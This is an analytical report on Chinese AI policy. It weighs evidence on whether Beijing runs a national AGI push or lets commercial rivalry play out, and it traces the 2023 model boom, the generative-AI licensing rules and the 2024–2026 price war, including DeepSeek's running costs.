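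So a single national project can include duplicated effort. But one authority paid for every uranium route, knew how the routes differed, and could close one when it stopped looking worthwhile. The teams did not compete for customers by cutting prices.

In Scherer's example, the Air Force could also build its prototypes one after another, starting a new one only when the last had disappointed. With at most three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. The main benefit of parallel work is speed, so a government that pays for parallel routes to AGI probably wants to get there quickly. That does not fit Chan's description of an unhurried government.

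A government that wants AI in use has less need to hurry. Scherer notes that parallel work becomes more attractive when the successful results differ and each is useful. For example, a planner has reason to want both a model that runs well in a factory and another that runs well on a phone. This is a good argument for having many developers, and it doesn't depend on an AGI push.

### How much the duplication can prove

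Many developers and provinces are doing similar work. How much this should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it would be under each of the three possibilities. Nobody can measure these probabilities, so the figures in the table are invented to illustrate the reasoning. The last column gives the result for a reader who began by thinking all three possibilities equally likely.

| Possibility | Chance of seeing this much duplication (invented) | Belief afterwards |
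|---|---|---|
| Single national project | 0.2 | 12% |
| State-run competition | 0.6 | 35% |
| No national AGI push | 0.9 | 53% |

The last column is each chance divided by the sum of the three, which is 1.7. The chance under a single project is low but not zero, because the project might leave commercial developers outside it or run several routes as the Manhattan Project did. The chance under a state-run competition is fairly high because the state wants several rivals, but it is not higher because a careful planner would also want them to differ. With no push, companies and provinces follow the market and their neighbours.

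On these numbers, duplication lowers the odds of a single project relative to no push by a factor of four and a half, but lowers the odds of a state-run competition by a factor of only one and a half. Someone who had thought a state-run competition twice as likely as no push would still think it somewhat more likely after seeing the duplication.

Readers may well dispute the 0.6. If they think a competent planner would insist on different recipes and never allow so many near-copies, they might put it at 0.3, and the duplication would then be three-to-one evidence against a push. If they think planners always lose control of such details, they might put it at 0.8, and the duplication would be almost no evidence either way. The disagreement is over how alike the Chinese efforts are and how good a planner Beijing is.

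The price cuts add little evidence beyond the duplication, so it would also be a mistake to multiply by one and a half again for them. When many companies sell near-identical models, a price war is generally to be expected, whoever prompted them to enter the market.

### What a planned competition rules out

The main objection to this view is that "tolerated on purpose" can explain whatever happens. If Beijing funds rival companies, it is running a competition. If it does nothing, it is letting the rivals fight. If it scolds the provinces, it is steering the competition, and if it finally backs one developer, it is picking the winner. Since no evidence could count against this account, we learn nothing about China from it.

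Nelson's planner is more useful because such a planner has to behave in certain ways. A planner paying for parallel routes to AGI should want the routes to differ and should object to copies. It should use test results to decide who gets more money, and withdraw public support from developers that keep failing. It should give chips to few enough teams that each can do serious work. Since the purpose is research, officials should also stop a price war that drains the leading developers' research budgets. If Beijing has the power to do these things but does none of them over several years, the claim of a planned AGI competition becomes hard to defend.

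Defenders could answer that Chinese planners are clumsy and often fail to control the provinces. That may be true, but each such excuse makes their view harder to test. A planner who cannot tell copies from new ideas, does not cut off losing firms and scatters chips behaves almost exactly like a government with no AGI plan, so we could not tell from the evidence which description is right.

Documents are better evidence of intent than outcomes, especially if officials wrote them before the rivalry took shape. An instruction to back several teams as a way of reaching AGI would be strong evidence. Praise in the Global Times for a race already under way is weak evidence, and so is a later speech in which an official takes credit for the winners. In Xu's example of land reform, the central government adopted the reforms after they had worked, so a reader who saw only the national policy could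 easily have thought Beijing had planned them from the start.

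## The third view: a national AGI push exists and the rivalry takes place inside it

Some analysts read existing Chinese plans and speeches as proof that Beijing has made AGI a national goal, and they see companies and provinces competing inside that effort. To support this view, they have to show that Beijing has an AGI goal and has organised state bodies, laboratories and companies around it, but not that it wanted a price war.

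### The case for a push

Johnson (2025) makes the strongest version of the argument in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Johnson argues that the Party has mobilized state institutions, elite laboratories and companies "in concert" under the "new national system", the official name for concentrating them on strategic technology. The state builds computing centres, pays for research and contests, and sets standards for testing models. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products at scale.

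Johnson thinks Beijing wants both AGI and AI in factories and expects each to help the other, whereas Chan and Brookings think it wants AI in factories instead of AGI. Wide use of AI brings growth and public support, and frontier research could give China a general AI that no foreign government can take away. If Johnson is right, a plan focused on factories and robots doesn't show that Beijing is indifferent to AGI.

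Most of Johnson's concrete evidence is local. In 2020 the Beijing city government, with two national ministries and two universities, set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) under Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher who had returned from the University of California. Its task is to build agents with core human mental abilities, so its goal is clearly AGI rather than commercial software. In 2023 the city promised shared computing power, open training data and research into embodied and brain-inspired routes to AGI.

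The contests that Johnson cites are weaker evidence. Inner Mongolia held one with more than 120 companies in December 2023, and another in Anhui drew over 300 teams days later. Both were for *applications* of general AI, and Anhui offered subsidies to winners who moved their projects there. A province trying to attract businesses would do the same in any fashionable industry.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes AGI as a goal that Chinese companies, institutes and the national government share. Its main example is a pair of projects in one development zone in Wuhan. The first began in May 2021, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone announced a general AI platform for the city's industry and research. The platform runs on Zidong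 Taichu, a large model that handles text, images and sound. The second began in November 2022, when a group led by Peking University, with Zhu as chief scientist, opened an institute to build a "large-scale social simulator".

The simulator is a three-dimensional virtual society with millions of simulated people, built from data on real individuals and public services. Officials could use it to try out a policy before imposing it, or to monitor how people move through a large city. Its developers, who favour embodied AI, expect AI to become more general by acting in this world, the way a child does. They give the AI built-in values that motivate it to explore, and Hannas and colleagues think the Party's priorities will shape those values.

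The two institutes represent what Hannas and colleagues call China's two largest state-funded AGI research blocs. One relies on large models that keep learning, the other on what Zhu calls "small data, big tasks". This split looks more like Nelson's planner paying for different routes than anything in the price war does. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice-minister of science, also called for China to explore AGI by multiple paths. His statement comes close to the kind of instruction that would be evidence of planned competition, but his paths were research methods and he did not assign them to rival companies.

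The Wuhan projects have little to do with the companies that have been cutting prices. The nearest link is Zhipu's origin at Tsinghua University, a member of Zhu's bloc. The projects also look small beside a frontier developer's. In September 2024 the computing centre that hosts Zidong Taichu had a capacity of 400 petaflops, roughly that of 400 Nvidia H100 chips if the figure uses the usual measure for AI work. Wuhan as a whole expected 75 times as much in 2025, spread over many centres. Hannas and colleagues also draw heavily on local newspapers, city notices and the institutes' own websites, whose writers have good reason to call an industrial software project AGI when funders favour AGI.

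### What the Chinese term means

Whether an official text mentions AGI depends on how one translates 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", but *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "for general use".

In *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, Kuo asks Hannas and Chang about common misconceptions, and they begin with the idea that the Chinese term for AGI means something else. They explain that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI in the early 2000s. They have studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and have found that writers use the two terms interchangeably and often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

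The writer Johanna Costigan disagrees in DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). She translates the term as "general-purpose" AI, which refers to the tool's range of uses and makes no claim about human-like intelligence. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, accepts either translation but warns that the Chinese term may not have the same connotations as "AGI".

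Hannas and Chang have good evidence of how specialists write, and it settles the meaning for a laboratory such as BIGAI. But officials also use *tongyong* in its everyday sense, so its meaning has to be judged separately in each text. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to coordinate "general" large models with "industry-specific" ones, and there the word can only mean that a model has many uses. In the current five-year plan, however, officials write of exploring *paths* towards *tongyong* AI. Chinese companies had been selling general-purpose chatbots for years and had no need to explore paths towards them, so AGI seems the better translation there.

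### The official texts from 2017 to 2026

Johnson traces the AGI goal to the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which in Johnson's translation lists research on "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Stanford's DigiChina project translates the same phrase as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The phrase is the last item in the first of eight entries in a box on basic theory. Johnson also cites the aim of "strong generalization capabilities", but in machine learning this usually means doing well on examples not seen in training, which is also desirable in narrow systems such as spam filters.

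The plan does have one bolder aim, a blend of human and machine intelligence whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". This aim appears in a long list that also covers sensors, drones and quantum computing, and the plan's basic principles include following the market and focusing on applications. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that the 2017 plan and later documents rarely mention general systems. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to venture into uncharted areas of AI. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI, but thinks the speech presupposed an ambition to build it.

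The Politburo first promoted 通用人工智能 (AGI) in the official summary of its meeting on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. Officials were to "pay attention to the development of AGI", in the translation by Jiang and Feng, while guarding against risk. The meeting was a quarterly one on the economy, and the technology passage in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* is about building a modern industrial system and extending China's lead in electric cars. People's Daily, the Party newspaper, then listed office work, medicines, remote sensing and weather forecasting as areas where China could gain from AI, according to the South China Morning Post.

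Those examples suit a general-purpose tool better than a machine equal to people, but a writer who gives practical examples may still mean the latter. On the day of the meeting, the Chinese broker Zheshang Securities told clients that the Politburo's phrase meant machines that think like people and can do many kinds of human work. Yet it expected the policy to help appliance makers, and the seven fields it recommended watching also included smart cars and care for the elderly.

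Johnson and the sceptics differ most over Xi's Politburo study session of April 2025. In Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi calls on China to "win superiority in the field of AI", to use the new national system and to be "strongly oriented toward applications". Johnson takes this as a tacit endorsement of AGI, given that it came soon after DeepSeek's success with its R1 model. But the summary doesn't mention AGI, as Toner noted, and Xi asked officials to concentrate their efforts on advanced chips and basic software. He also wanted companies to lead innovation. The session is good evidence of an organised push for technological independence, but the AGI goal is Johnson's inference.

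The AI+ opinions followed in August 2025. Johnson writes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", but the 70 and 90 per cent adoption targets measure the use of AI in areas such as science, industry and public administration. By March 2026, Particle's *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan* was summarising the goal as bringing AI into 90 per cent of the economy. China could meet either version of the goal by improving today's models without ever building AGI, and building AGI in one laboratory would not guarantee that it met either.

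The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring routes to AGI at the end of a sentence on encouraging AI agents, embodied intelligence and other technologies. Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, has "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the translator added "actively". The Chinese sentence, reproduced in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has only "explore". According to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, the cautious verb suggests that Beijing doubts that training ever larger models is the only way to more general AI, or does not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

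Officials are less cautious elsewhere in the plan. The "extraordinary measures" that Lin cites are for breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other fields. Officials also undertake to develop fault-tolerant quantum computers and build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". That system is the plan's firmest commitment to anything like AGI, and it appears under brain science. The AI entry covers chips, model design, interpretability and data. The plan offers feasibility studies for the very large computing clusters that frontier training would need.

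The plan gives the second view some support as well. Officials want to improve "race-track" selection, in which several teams attempt the same task, and to fund projects on which experts disagree. They also want to let leading companies choose their own technical routes in state projects. But these methods apply to all of Chinese science, and Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, leaves out AGI.

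Johnson is right that official interest has grown since 2017. But the national texts still give no date, measure or sum of money for AGI, although officials have set dates and percentages for AI adoption. The later warning in *Qiushi* suggests that some Party writers take very advanced AI seriously as a danger, but it does not commit anyone to building it.

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not join unrestrained international competition in AI. Taken at face value, this conflicts with Johnson's picture of a contest between political systems, but a government can refuse to race the United States and still pursue AGI at its own pace. Ding was also talking about competition between countries, so his statement has no bearing on whether Beijing would restrain companies at home.

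### How a push could contain a price war

Johnson does not discuss the price cuts, but his account can easily include them. If the state wants AI in every office as well as progress at the frontier, developers that cut prices help with the first goal. More customers may also give developers money and experience for building the next model. ByteDance's low token prices could serve a national goal even if the company did not know or care about it.

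In DigiChina's collection, Charles Sun of Yale explains how the state can steer companies while leaving them to compete. The finance ministry has proposed that public bodies comparing bids treat Chinese products as 20 per cent cheaper than they are. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final, because public contracts in effect required it. Sun concludes that the state makes following its priorities the cheapest choice without telling companies which models to build, and that the companies continue to compete for customers. This is a plausible account of rivalry inside a national push, but Sun's examples concern Chinese chips and wider use of AI, not AGI.

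Cheap tokens can also hold back frontier research. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and its price cuts attract so many users that 6,000 chips are needed to serve them, leaving only 4,000 for training. If customers pay more than the service costs, the company can put the profit towards more chips, provided it can buy them. If it sells below cost, it loses both the chip time and the money. Johnson's two aims therefore support each other only at some prices.

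Chan's point about the H200 is less of a problem for Johnson, who could reply that Beijing restricted imports because it wants AGI to run on Chinese chips, even if that takes longer. The reply is reasonable, but it faces the same objection as the idea of a planned competition, which is that any policy can be made to fit. A better test is whether the state funds things that only an AGI push would need, such as very large training runs.

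Johnson offers little evidence of this kind and relies more on plans, speeches and company statements than on budgets. Eddie Wu of Alibaba has called AGI a certainty and said that the ultimate goal is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The investment firm Shanda hired a Tsinghua professor, Dai Jifeng, to build an AGI company that could compete with DeepSeek. Johnson sees private capital "moving to match Party priorities", but investors in California have made the same bets with no Party priorities to match. Since Johnson wrote, the national AI fund has bought shares in DeepSeek, which put a small amount of state money into a leading developer.

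## The hundred-model war of 2023: who started it and who ended it

Before ChatGPT, the state played a much larger part in Chinese model-building than its small stake in DeepSeek suggests. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, studied 26 large AI models that Chinese developers released between 2020 and 2022. According to their list of developers, at least one of three government-sponsored laboratories worked on 11 of these models. The most prominent laboratory was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which opened in 2018, sponsored by the science ministry and the Beijing city government. BAAI is separate from Song-Chun Zhu's BIGAI, but Ding and Xiao thought it was also explicitly aiming at AGI. In August 2022, BAAI, Tsinghua University and Zhipu released GLM-130B, a language model they had trained on 96 Nvidia chips over two months.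 Another of the three laboratories, in Shenzhen, lent Baidu computing power for a 260-billion-parameter model.

The government therefore already had the institutions for a wave of language models, but the wave came only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Baidu showed Ernie Bot in March 2023, and by then Chinese entrepreneurs were already talking of a hundred-model war. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April. On 28 April, six weeks after Baidu showed Ernie Bot, the Politburo told officials to pay attention to AGI. That September, Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua, estimated in China Daily's *Nation sets impressive pace on AI applications* (2023) that about 100 Chinese companies had entered generative AI in the previous six months.

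This order of events points to a market reaction, with officials a few weeks behind the companies. Officials did help, with local authorities offering developers public computing power by the end of May, according to Asia News Network's *China making headway in large-scale AI models* (2023). Chinese developers also had the home market largely to themselves, because neither ChatGPT nor Google's Bard was officially available on the mainland. But at a Beijing forum that month, Zhao Zhiyun, who headed a research institute under the science ministry, asked for more "overall planning and coordination of resources" and regretted that universities and companies were working together less. Her request suggests that no one in Beijing was directing the rush.

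### Counting the models

The best-known figures for the boom measure different things. Zhao's institute published its count at the forum, and The Japan Times reported the broker CLSA's count that autumn. Robin Li of Baidu took his figure from a third party's report, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu warns China's AI models rush risks wasting resources*. MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) give the Cyberspace Administration of China's figures for the end of 2024 and 2025, and the agency's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives its latest. The largest total, from the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, appears in China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025).

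| Date | Count | Who counted | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 79 | Science-ministry institute | Models with more than 1 billion parameters |
| Autumn 2023 | at least 130 | CLSA | Large language models, apart from dozens of industry-specific versions |
| October 2023 | 238 | Robin Li's third-party source | Large models released |
| End of 2024 | 302 | Cyberspace Administration | Services that have completed national filing |
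| July 2025 | 1,509 | World AI Conference | Large models released to date |
| End of 2025 | 748 | Cyberspace Administration | Services that have completed national filing |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | Cyberspace Administration | Services that have completed national filing |

Only some of the rise from 79 to 238, which Li presented as growth over a few months, was growth. CLSA's total from the same autumn was a little over half of Li's, so the counts probably used different criteria. The institute left out models below a billion parameters, and Li did not say whether the third party had done the same.

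The official figures cover services open to the public, which may be as small as a feature on a phone. The three phone services that the regulator announced in September 2026 came from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, according to etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that the totals equal neither the number of models nor the number of companies. A model that a hospital or a steelworks uses only internally needs no filing. This is one reason the conference could count 1,509 models when the regulator had filings for only a few hundred services.

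None of these figures shows how many developers trained a model from scratch, which matters most for judging duplicated effort. A developer that trains its own large model has to pay for weeks or months of chip time, while one that downloads somebody else's model, adjusts it slightly and renames it pays very little. In March 2024 Geopolitechs' *Five Real Problems of China's Large Language Model Industry*, drawing on the Chinese business magazine Caijing, divided the field into original models, repackaged foreign ones and "assembled" ones, which combine several smaller models to look like a large one. Original models were the fewest, so if the three kinds cover the whole field, fewer than a third were original. That would mean at most 43 of CLSA's 130 or 79 of Li's 238. People in the industry told Caijing that models near the top of the rankings tended to be the most heavily repackaged, because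 even slight changes to the borrowed model made it perform worse.

It is not always clear whether a model is a copy or original work. Foreign developers accused Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI of taking LLaMA, a model Meta had published, and renaming two of its components. The company replied that it had used an open design but trained its own parameters from scratch. If so, it had paid the full cost of training a model whose basic design already existed. A planner would count much of this work as duplication, but 01.AI could still fairly call the model its own.

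A few months earlier, Lee had told China Daily why a company might do this. He said that open models could not match the best private ones, so companies relying on them would be limited in what they could achieve, and that foreign owners might cut off access. These commercial reasons for duplicating work would have applied whatever Beijing wanted.

### Who paid

The large internet companies seem to have paid for most of the serious training. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu were among the main bulk buyers of Nvidia's A100 chip in 2023, when its price doubled, according to a long-standing Nvidia partner whom Geopolitechs cites. Few start-ups bought in bulk. Some well-known ones asked the partner to announce a "strategic partnership" that involved no payment, so that outsiders would think they were spending on compute.

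Even the electricity was expensive for a small company. At Chinese industrial prices, powering and cooling a server with eight A100s costs about 200 yuan a day. Outside analysts estimated that OpenAI had used about 3,600 such servers, which would cost around 260 million yuan a year to power and cool in China.

Venture investors and the internet companies funded the start-ups. Alibaba had put billions of dollars into at least five of the leading ones while developing its own Qwen models, according to *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, a commentary by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. In early 2024 Alibaba and the venture firm HongShan led a $1 billion investment in Moonshot that valued it at $2.5 billion, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. By investing in rivals while competing with them, Alibaba backed parallel attempts,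 much as Nelson advised the Air Force to do. It acted more like a planner in this respect than any ministry did, though its aim was presumably profit and the attempts were rather alike.

State money reached model developers through universities and institutes, and through cities that bought shares in companies such as Zhipu and StepFun. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory each had a model ready for the public in 2023. Of the 79 models that Zhao's institute counted, 38 were from Beijing and 20 from Guangdong. Those two, along with Shanghai and Zhejiang, had bought the most AI servers over the previous three years. Models appeared where the companies, universities and chips already were, as one would expect if nobody was assigning them to provinces.

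### What the licence did

The central government's firmest action in 2023 was to decide when the public could use the models. The Cyberspace Administration revised its April draft after hearing from companies and others, and seven agencies issued the final measures in July, which took effect on 15 August. PwC (2023) read them as supporting innovation as well as imposing duties on providers. According to TechNode's *China approves 346 generative AI services under national registration scheme* (2025), a company must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must also respect "core socialist values".

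The regulator cleared the first eight models on 31 August. Yicai's *Baidu, SenseTime, ByteDance among first eight to open public access to LLMs* lists Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime, Zhipu, MiniMax and the two state institutes among their developers. Almost 80 Chinese models of more than a billion parameters existed by then. All eight developers were in Beijing or Shanghai, but TechNode's *11 Chinese tech companies granted permission to fully release ChatGPT-like tools* (2023) reported that Huawei, Tencent and iFlytek, based elsewhere, also had permission and were preparing to launch. Alibaba was not on the list, though a source in its cloud unit said its chatbot had completed the filing process.

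*Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'* (Confino, Fortune, 2023) suggested that the new rules might thin out the field. The rules did delay it. MERICS blames heavy regulatory requirements for China's late start, and Baidu waited more than five months after showing Ernie Bot to open it to everyone.

But Article 2 of the measures exempts companies, universities and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so any of them could train one without a licence. The delay may even have helped newcomers. Baichuan, which Wang Xiaochuan founded only in 2023, opened its chatbot to the public on the same day as Baidu, despite Baidu's head start of several months.

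Approvals then came steadily. The regulator's figures imply that it had cleared 64 services by the end of 2023. It added 238 in 2024, which matches Li's figure only by coincidence, then 446 in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. Its announcements list no refusals, so some small teams may have failed or given up unnoticed by outsiders. Even so, the government could have stopped at eight if it had wanted only a few developers.

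The filing system also gives companies a reason not to train their own models. An app that calls a model already on the national list only needs to register with the local cyberspace office, and local offices had registered 955 such apps and features by the end of October 2026. Robin Li had been asking for something close to this.

### Robin Li's complaint

At a forum in Shenzhen on 15 November 2023, Li said that companies, industries and even cities were stockpiling chips and building computing centres to train their own models from scratch, and that this repeated work was an enormous waste of social resources. He compared a large model to a computer's operating system, which thousands of programs share, and said China needed a million applications rather than a hundred large models.

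He also thought many of the new models would be of little use because they had too few parameters and too little training data to acquire new abilities. The South China Morning Post reported that most open Chinese models at the time had 6 to 13 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the model behind ChatGPT.

Li asked the government to support demand by encouraging companies to build applications on existing models. Li apparently thought industrial policy in 2023 was helping model developers more than the people who used their models.

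Baidu stood to gain if the government agreed to move subsidies from model-builders to application-builders. The applications would need a model to run on, and on Li's figures that would most often have been Baidu's. He claimed that developers were using Ernie more than the other 200-odd Chinese models combined, according to Pandaily's *Baidu CEO Robin Li Comments On China's AI Industry* (2023). Baidu had released Ernie 4.0 a month before and had begun charging 59.9 yuan a month for it.

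The complaint still had some basis. Investors were also warning of a shakeout, and Caijing's account of repackaged models supports the charge that much of the work was repetitive. But if officials had turned Li's advice into a limit on the number of developers and chosen a handful of national champions in November 2023, they would probably have passed over DeepSeek, then a few-months-old offshoot of a hedge fund. A change in subsidies alone would not have hurt DeepSeek, because its owner funded it.

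### How the field narrowed

Some developers dropped out of the most expensive part of the race in 2024 and 2025. Xinmin Weekly (2025) described a 2024 reshuffle that left three camps: the internet giants, highly valued new start-ups, and older AI companies. Among the Six Tigers, 01.AI and Baichuan stopped trying to compete in every area. Kai-Fu Lee told the Chinese press in January 2025 that 01.AI would no longer chase the largest models, which he thought only big companies could afford. The company also set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business. Baichuan narrowed its work to medicine.

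By Lee's own account, 01.AI left for financial reasons. Baichuan's exit also looks like a business decision. The licence requirement can't have forced it, since Baichuan had been among the first companies to open a chatbot to the public. There is no sign of an official order in either case.

The other four of the six still train general models. Zhipu and MiniMax are now listed companies, and Zhipu raised about HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares in July 2026, according to a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. Moonshot, like DeepSeek, has released open models with more than a trillion parameters. StepFun has survived with a good deal of state capital, so in its case officials may have affected the outcome.

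Investors have also been making larger deals. Chinese AI companies raised about 250 billion yuan in 1,255 deals in the first half of 2026, according to official figures in UDN's *大陸生成式AI用戶破7億 普及率逾5成 從「嘗鮮」走入日常* (2026). The average deal was about 200 million yuan, up from about 85 million in 2025. The figures cover all of AI, including robots, so they only suggest that funding for models has become concentrated in the same way.

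However, the race never narrowed to two or three developers. Jernite and colleagues count 15 Chinese organisations that have released very large original models since the start of 2025, and Xiaomi, Meituan and miHoYo joined after the supposed shakeout. According to TechNode's *Baidu Create 2026* (2026), Li said in May 2026 that the contest had moved from models to agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. That may be where companies hope to make money, but they have kept training models.

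### The episode and the three views

The origin of the boom is good evidence for Chan, Brookings and others who see no national AGI push, because companies moved first, to catch up with ChatGPT, and officials reacted. It is much weaker evidence of what Beijing has wanted since AGI entered the five-year plan. It also fits poorly with Lin's account of a government struggling to impose order, because China's largest internet companies held back the general release of their chatbots until the regulator was ready.

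Public computing power, quick approvals and official praise give some support to the view that the state planned the competition. The government's *National Informatisation Development Report (2023)* lists the move from a "hundred-model war" in research to "a hundred flowers" in applications among the country's achievements, but it was published in August 2024, after the event. The approval process was also a poor tool for running a competition, because the regulator was checking security and content, and a planner would also have needed to know whether the models differed and which were best.

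The years before ChatGPT lend some support to Johnson's account. State-backed researchers pursuing AGI helped build the model that gave Zhipu its start, so a publicly funded effort contributed to the commercial race but did not direct it. In August 2023, the two state institutes received their approvals on the same day as Baidu, ByteDance and a start-up less than a year old.

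## What drove the price cuts of 2024 to 2026

Chinese developers could have cut their prices because their models had become cheaper to run, because they were willing to lose money to win customers, or because the state was covering part of the cost. Only state payments would be direct evidence of government involvement in the price war. The evidence varies considerably from company to company. Prices have also not fallen steadily. Several well-known developers raised theirs in 2026, some in the same weeks that rivals were cutting.

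### Fifteen days in May 2024

Prices were already falling slowly in 2023 as developers learned to train and run models more efficiently. The price war began on 6 May 2024, when DeepSeek released V2, a model with 236 billion parameters, and charged 2 yuan per million output tokens. Baidu was then charging 120 yuan for Ernie 4.0. Zhipu and three of the internet giants responded within fifteen days. The prices below, in yuan per million tokens, come from KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China as Alibaba Cloud enters the fray*.

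| Date (2024) | Company and model | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek, V2 | new model | 1 for input, 2 for output |
| 11 May | Zhipu, GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| 15 May | ByteDance, Doubao | – | 0.8 |
| 21 May | Alibaba, Qwen-Long | 20 | 0.5 |
| 21 May | Baidu, Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | – | free |
| 21 May | 01.AI, Yi-Large | 20 | 20 |

Alibaba's new price undercut the one ByteDance had announced six days earlier, and Baidu responded to Alibaba within four hours. No company can make a model that much cheaper to run in four hours, so the companies must have timed their cuts in response to rivals' announcements. They may still have earned something on every token if their old prices were far above their costs.

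According to KrASIA, a fully busy DeepSeek server could bring in up to $35.40 an hour at a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service) of more than 70 per cent. The server therefore cost at most about $10.60 an hour to run, and DeepSeek would have broken even if it was busy 30 per cent of the time. If the margin was the same on input and output, a million input tokens cost DeepSeek about 0.3 yuan. Alibaba could have covered its costs at a price of 0.5 yuan only if it ran its model almost as efficiently as DeepSeek and kept its servers fairly busy.

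Baidu's case is simpler, because a free service is priced below cost. But Baidu made only its lighter models free, and according to KrASIA, the large companies use their models to attract customers to their cloud businesses.

Kai-Fu Lee, by contrast, said on 21 May that 01.AI would stay out of the price war. The company kept its price at 20 yuan, forty times what Alibaba was now charging for Qwen-Long. The two models were not equivalent, so the comparison overstates how much extra 01.AI was charging for its name. Even so, 01.AI was a small company that had to persuade customers its model was worth many times the price of a much larger company's.

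### How a token became cheaper to produce

The cost of running a model fell a great deal in these years, and DeepSeek has published enough of its methods to show how. A large saving comes from activating only part of the model for each token, as MiniMax's M4 does. Most of the parameters are in blocks called "experts", and only a few of these process each token. In the models DeepSeek was running in early 2025, each layer had 256 experts and used eight for each token, according to 陳 (2025), in *545%！DeepSeek首披露成本利潤率*.

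DeepSeek's later designs reduce computation further. V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, has 552 billion parameters but activates about 8 billion to read a token and 16 billion to write one, according to 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*. Because computation depends mainly on the active parameters, writing a token takes about 3 per cent of the computation that a model of the same size would need if it used all its parameters.

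The inactive experts still have to stay in the chips' memory for the next token. A developer with few customers pays for all that memory but makes little use of it. DeepSeek spreads the experts over many chips and processes many customers' requests together, so that every expert is well used. To generate text, it now links 64 to 128 chips into one unit.

The cost per token falls as traffic grows, so a price cut that brings in enough customers lowers the cost per token for all of them. This can make it hard to tell whether a company is passing on savings or buying market share. DeepSeek may have been doing some of both in 2024.

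Memory also limits how many long conversations a chip can handle at once. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token, the chip stores a set of numbers for every earlier token, known as the KV cache. V4.1 Flash needs about 890 bytes of this storage per token, roughly a quarter of what the previous generation needed. A conversation of a million tokens takes up about 0.9 gigabytes instead of 3.6. A chip with 90 gigabytes free, for example, could hold about a hundred such conversations, up from twenty-five.

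Developers can also keep the stored numbers in a cache after a reply and reuse them when the customer sends the same text again. This matters most for agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. DeepSeek recommends keeping the cache for at least 72 hours and charges very little for input read from it.

The records of one business show how much the discount is worth. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* describes a call-centre consultancy that used Claude agents to write software in September 2026. Over 27 days, the agents read 388.5 billion tokens and wrote only 393 million. Of the tokens they read, 374.2 billion were repeats that came from the cache. DeepSeek's off-peak prices for V4.1 Flash are $0.15 per million tokens of new input, $0.003 for cached input and $0.60 for output. In millions of tokens, the same work would cost

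14,300 × $0.15 + 374,200 × $0.003 + 393 × $0.60 ≈ $3,500.

If DeepSeek charged the full price for all input, the bill would be about $58,500. The price lists of May 2024 gave one figure for input, which is a poor guide to what such a customer pays.

The consultancy also rented a server with four Nvidia chips and ran V4.1 Flash itself. The server cost about $441 a day, while DeepSeek would have charged between $184 and $223 for the same work. The gap is weak evidence that DeepSeek sells below cost, because the consultancy paid retail rent for a single machine and lacked the dozens of linked chips and the steady flow of other customers that make the model cheap to run.

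### What DeepSeek earns on a token

DeepSeek first published figures on its running costs in March 2025. They covered 24 hours at the end of February, when it served its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia H800 chips that would have cost $87,072 to rent at $2 an hour each. At R1's prices, the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek reported a cost-profit ratio (profit divided by cost) of 545 per cent, which is equivalent to a gross margin of 84.5 per cent.

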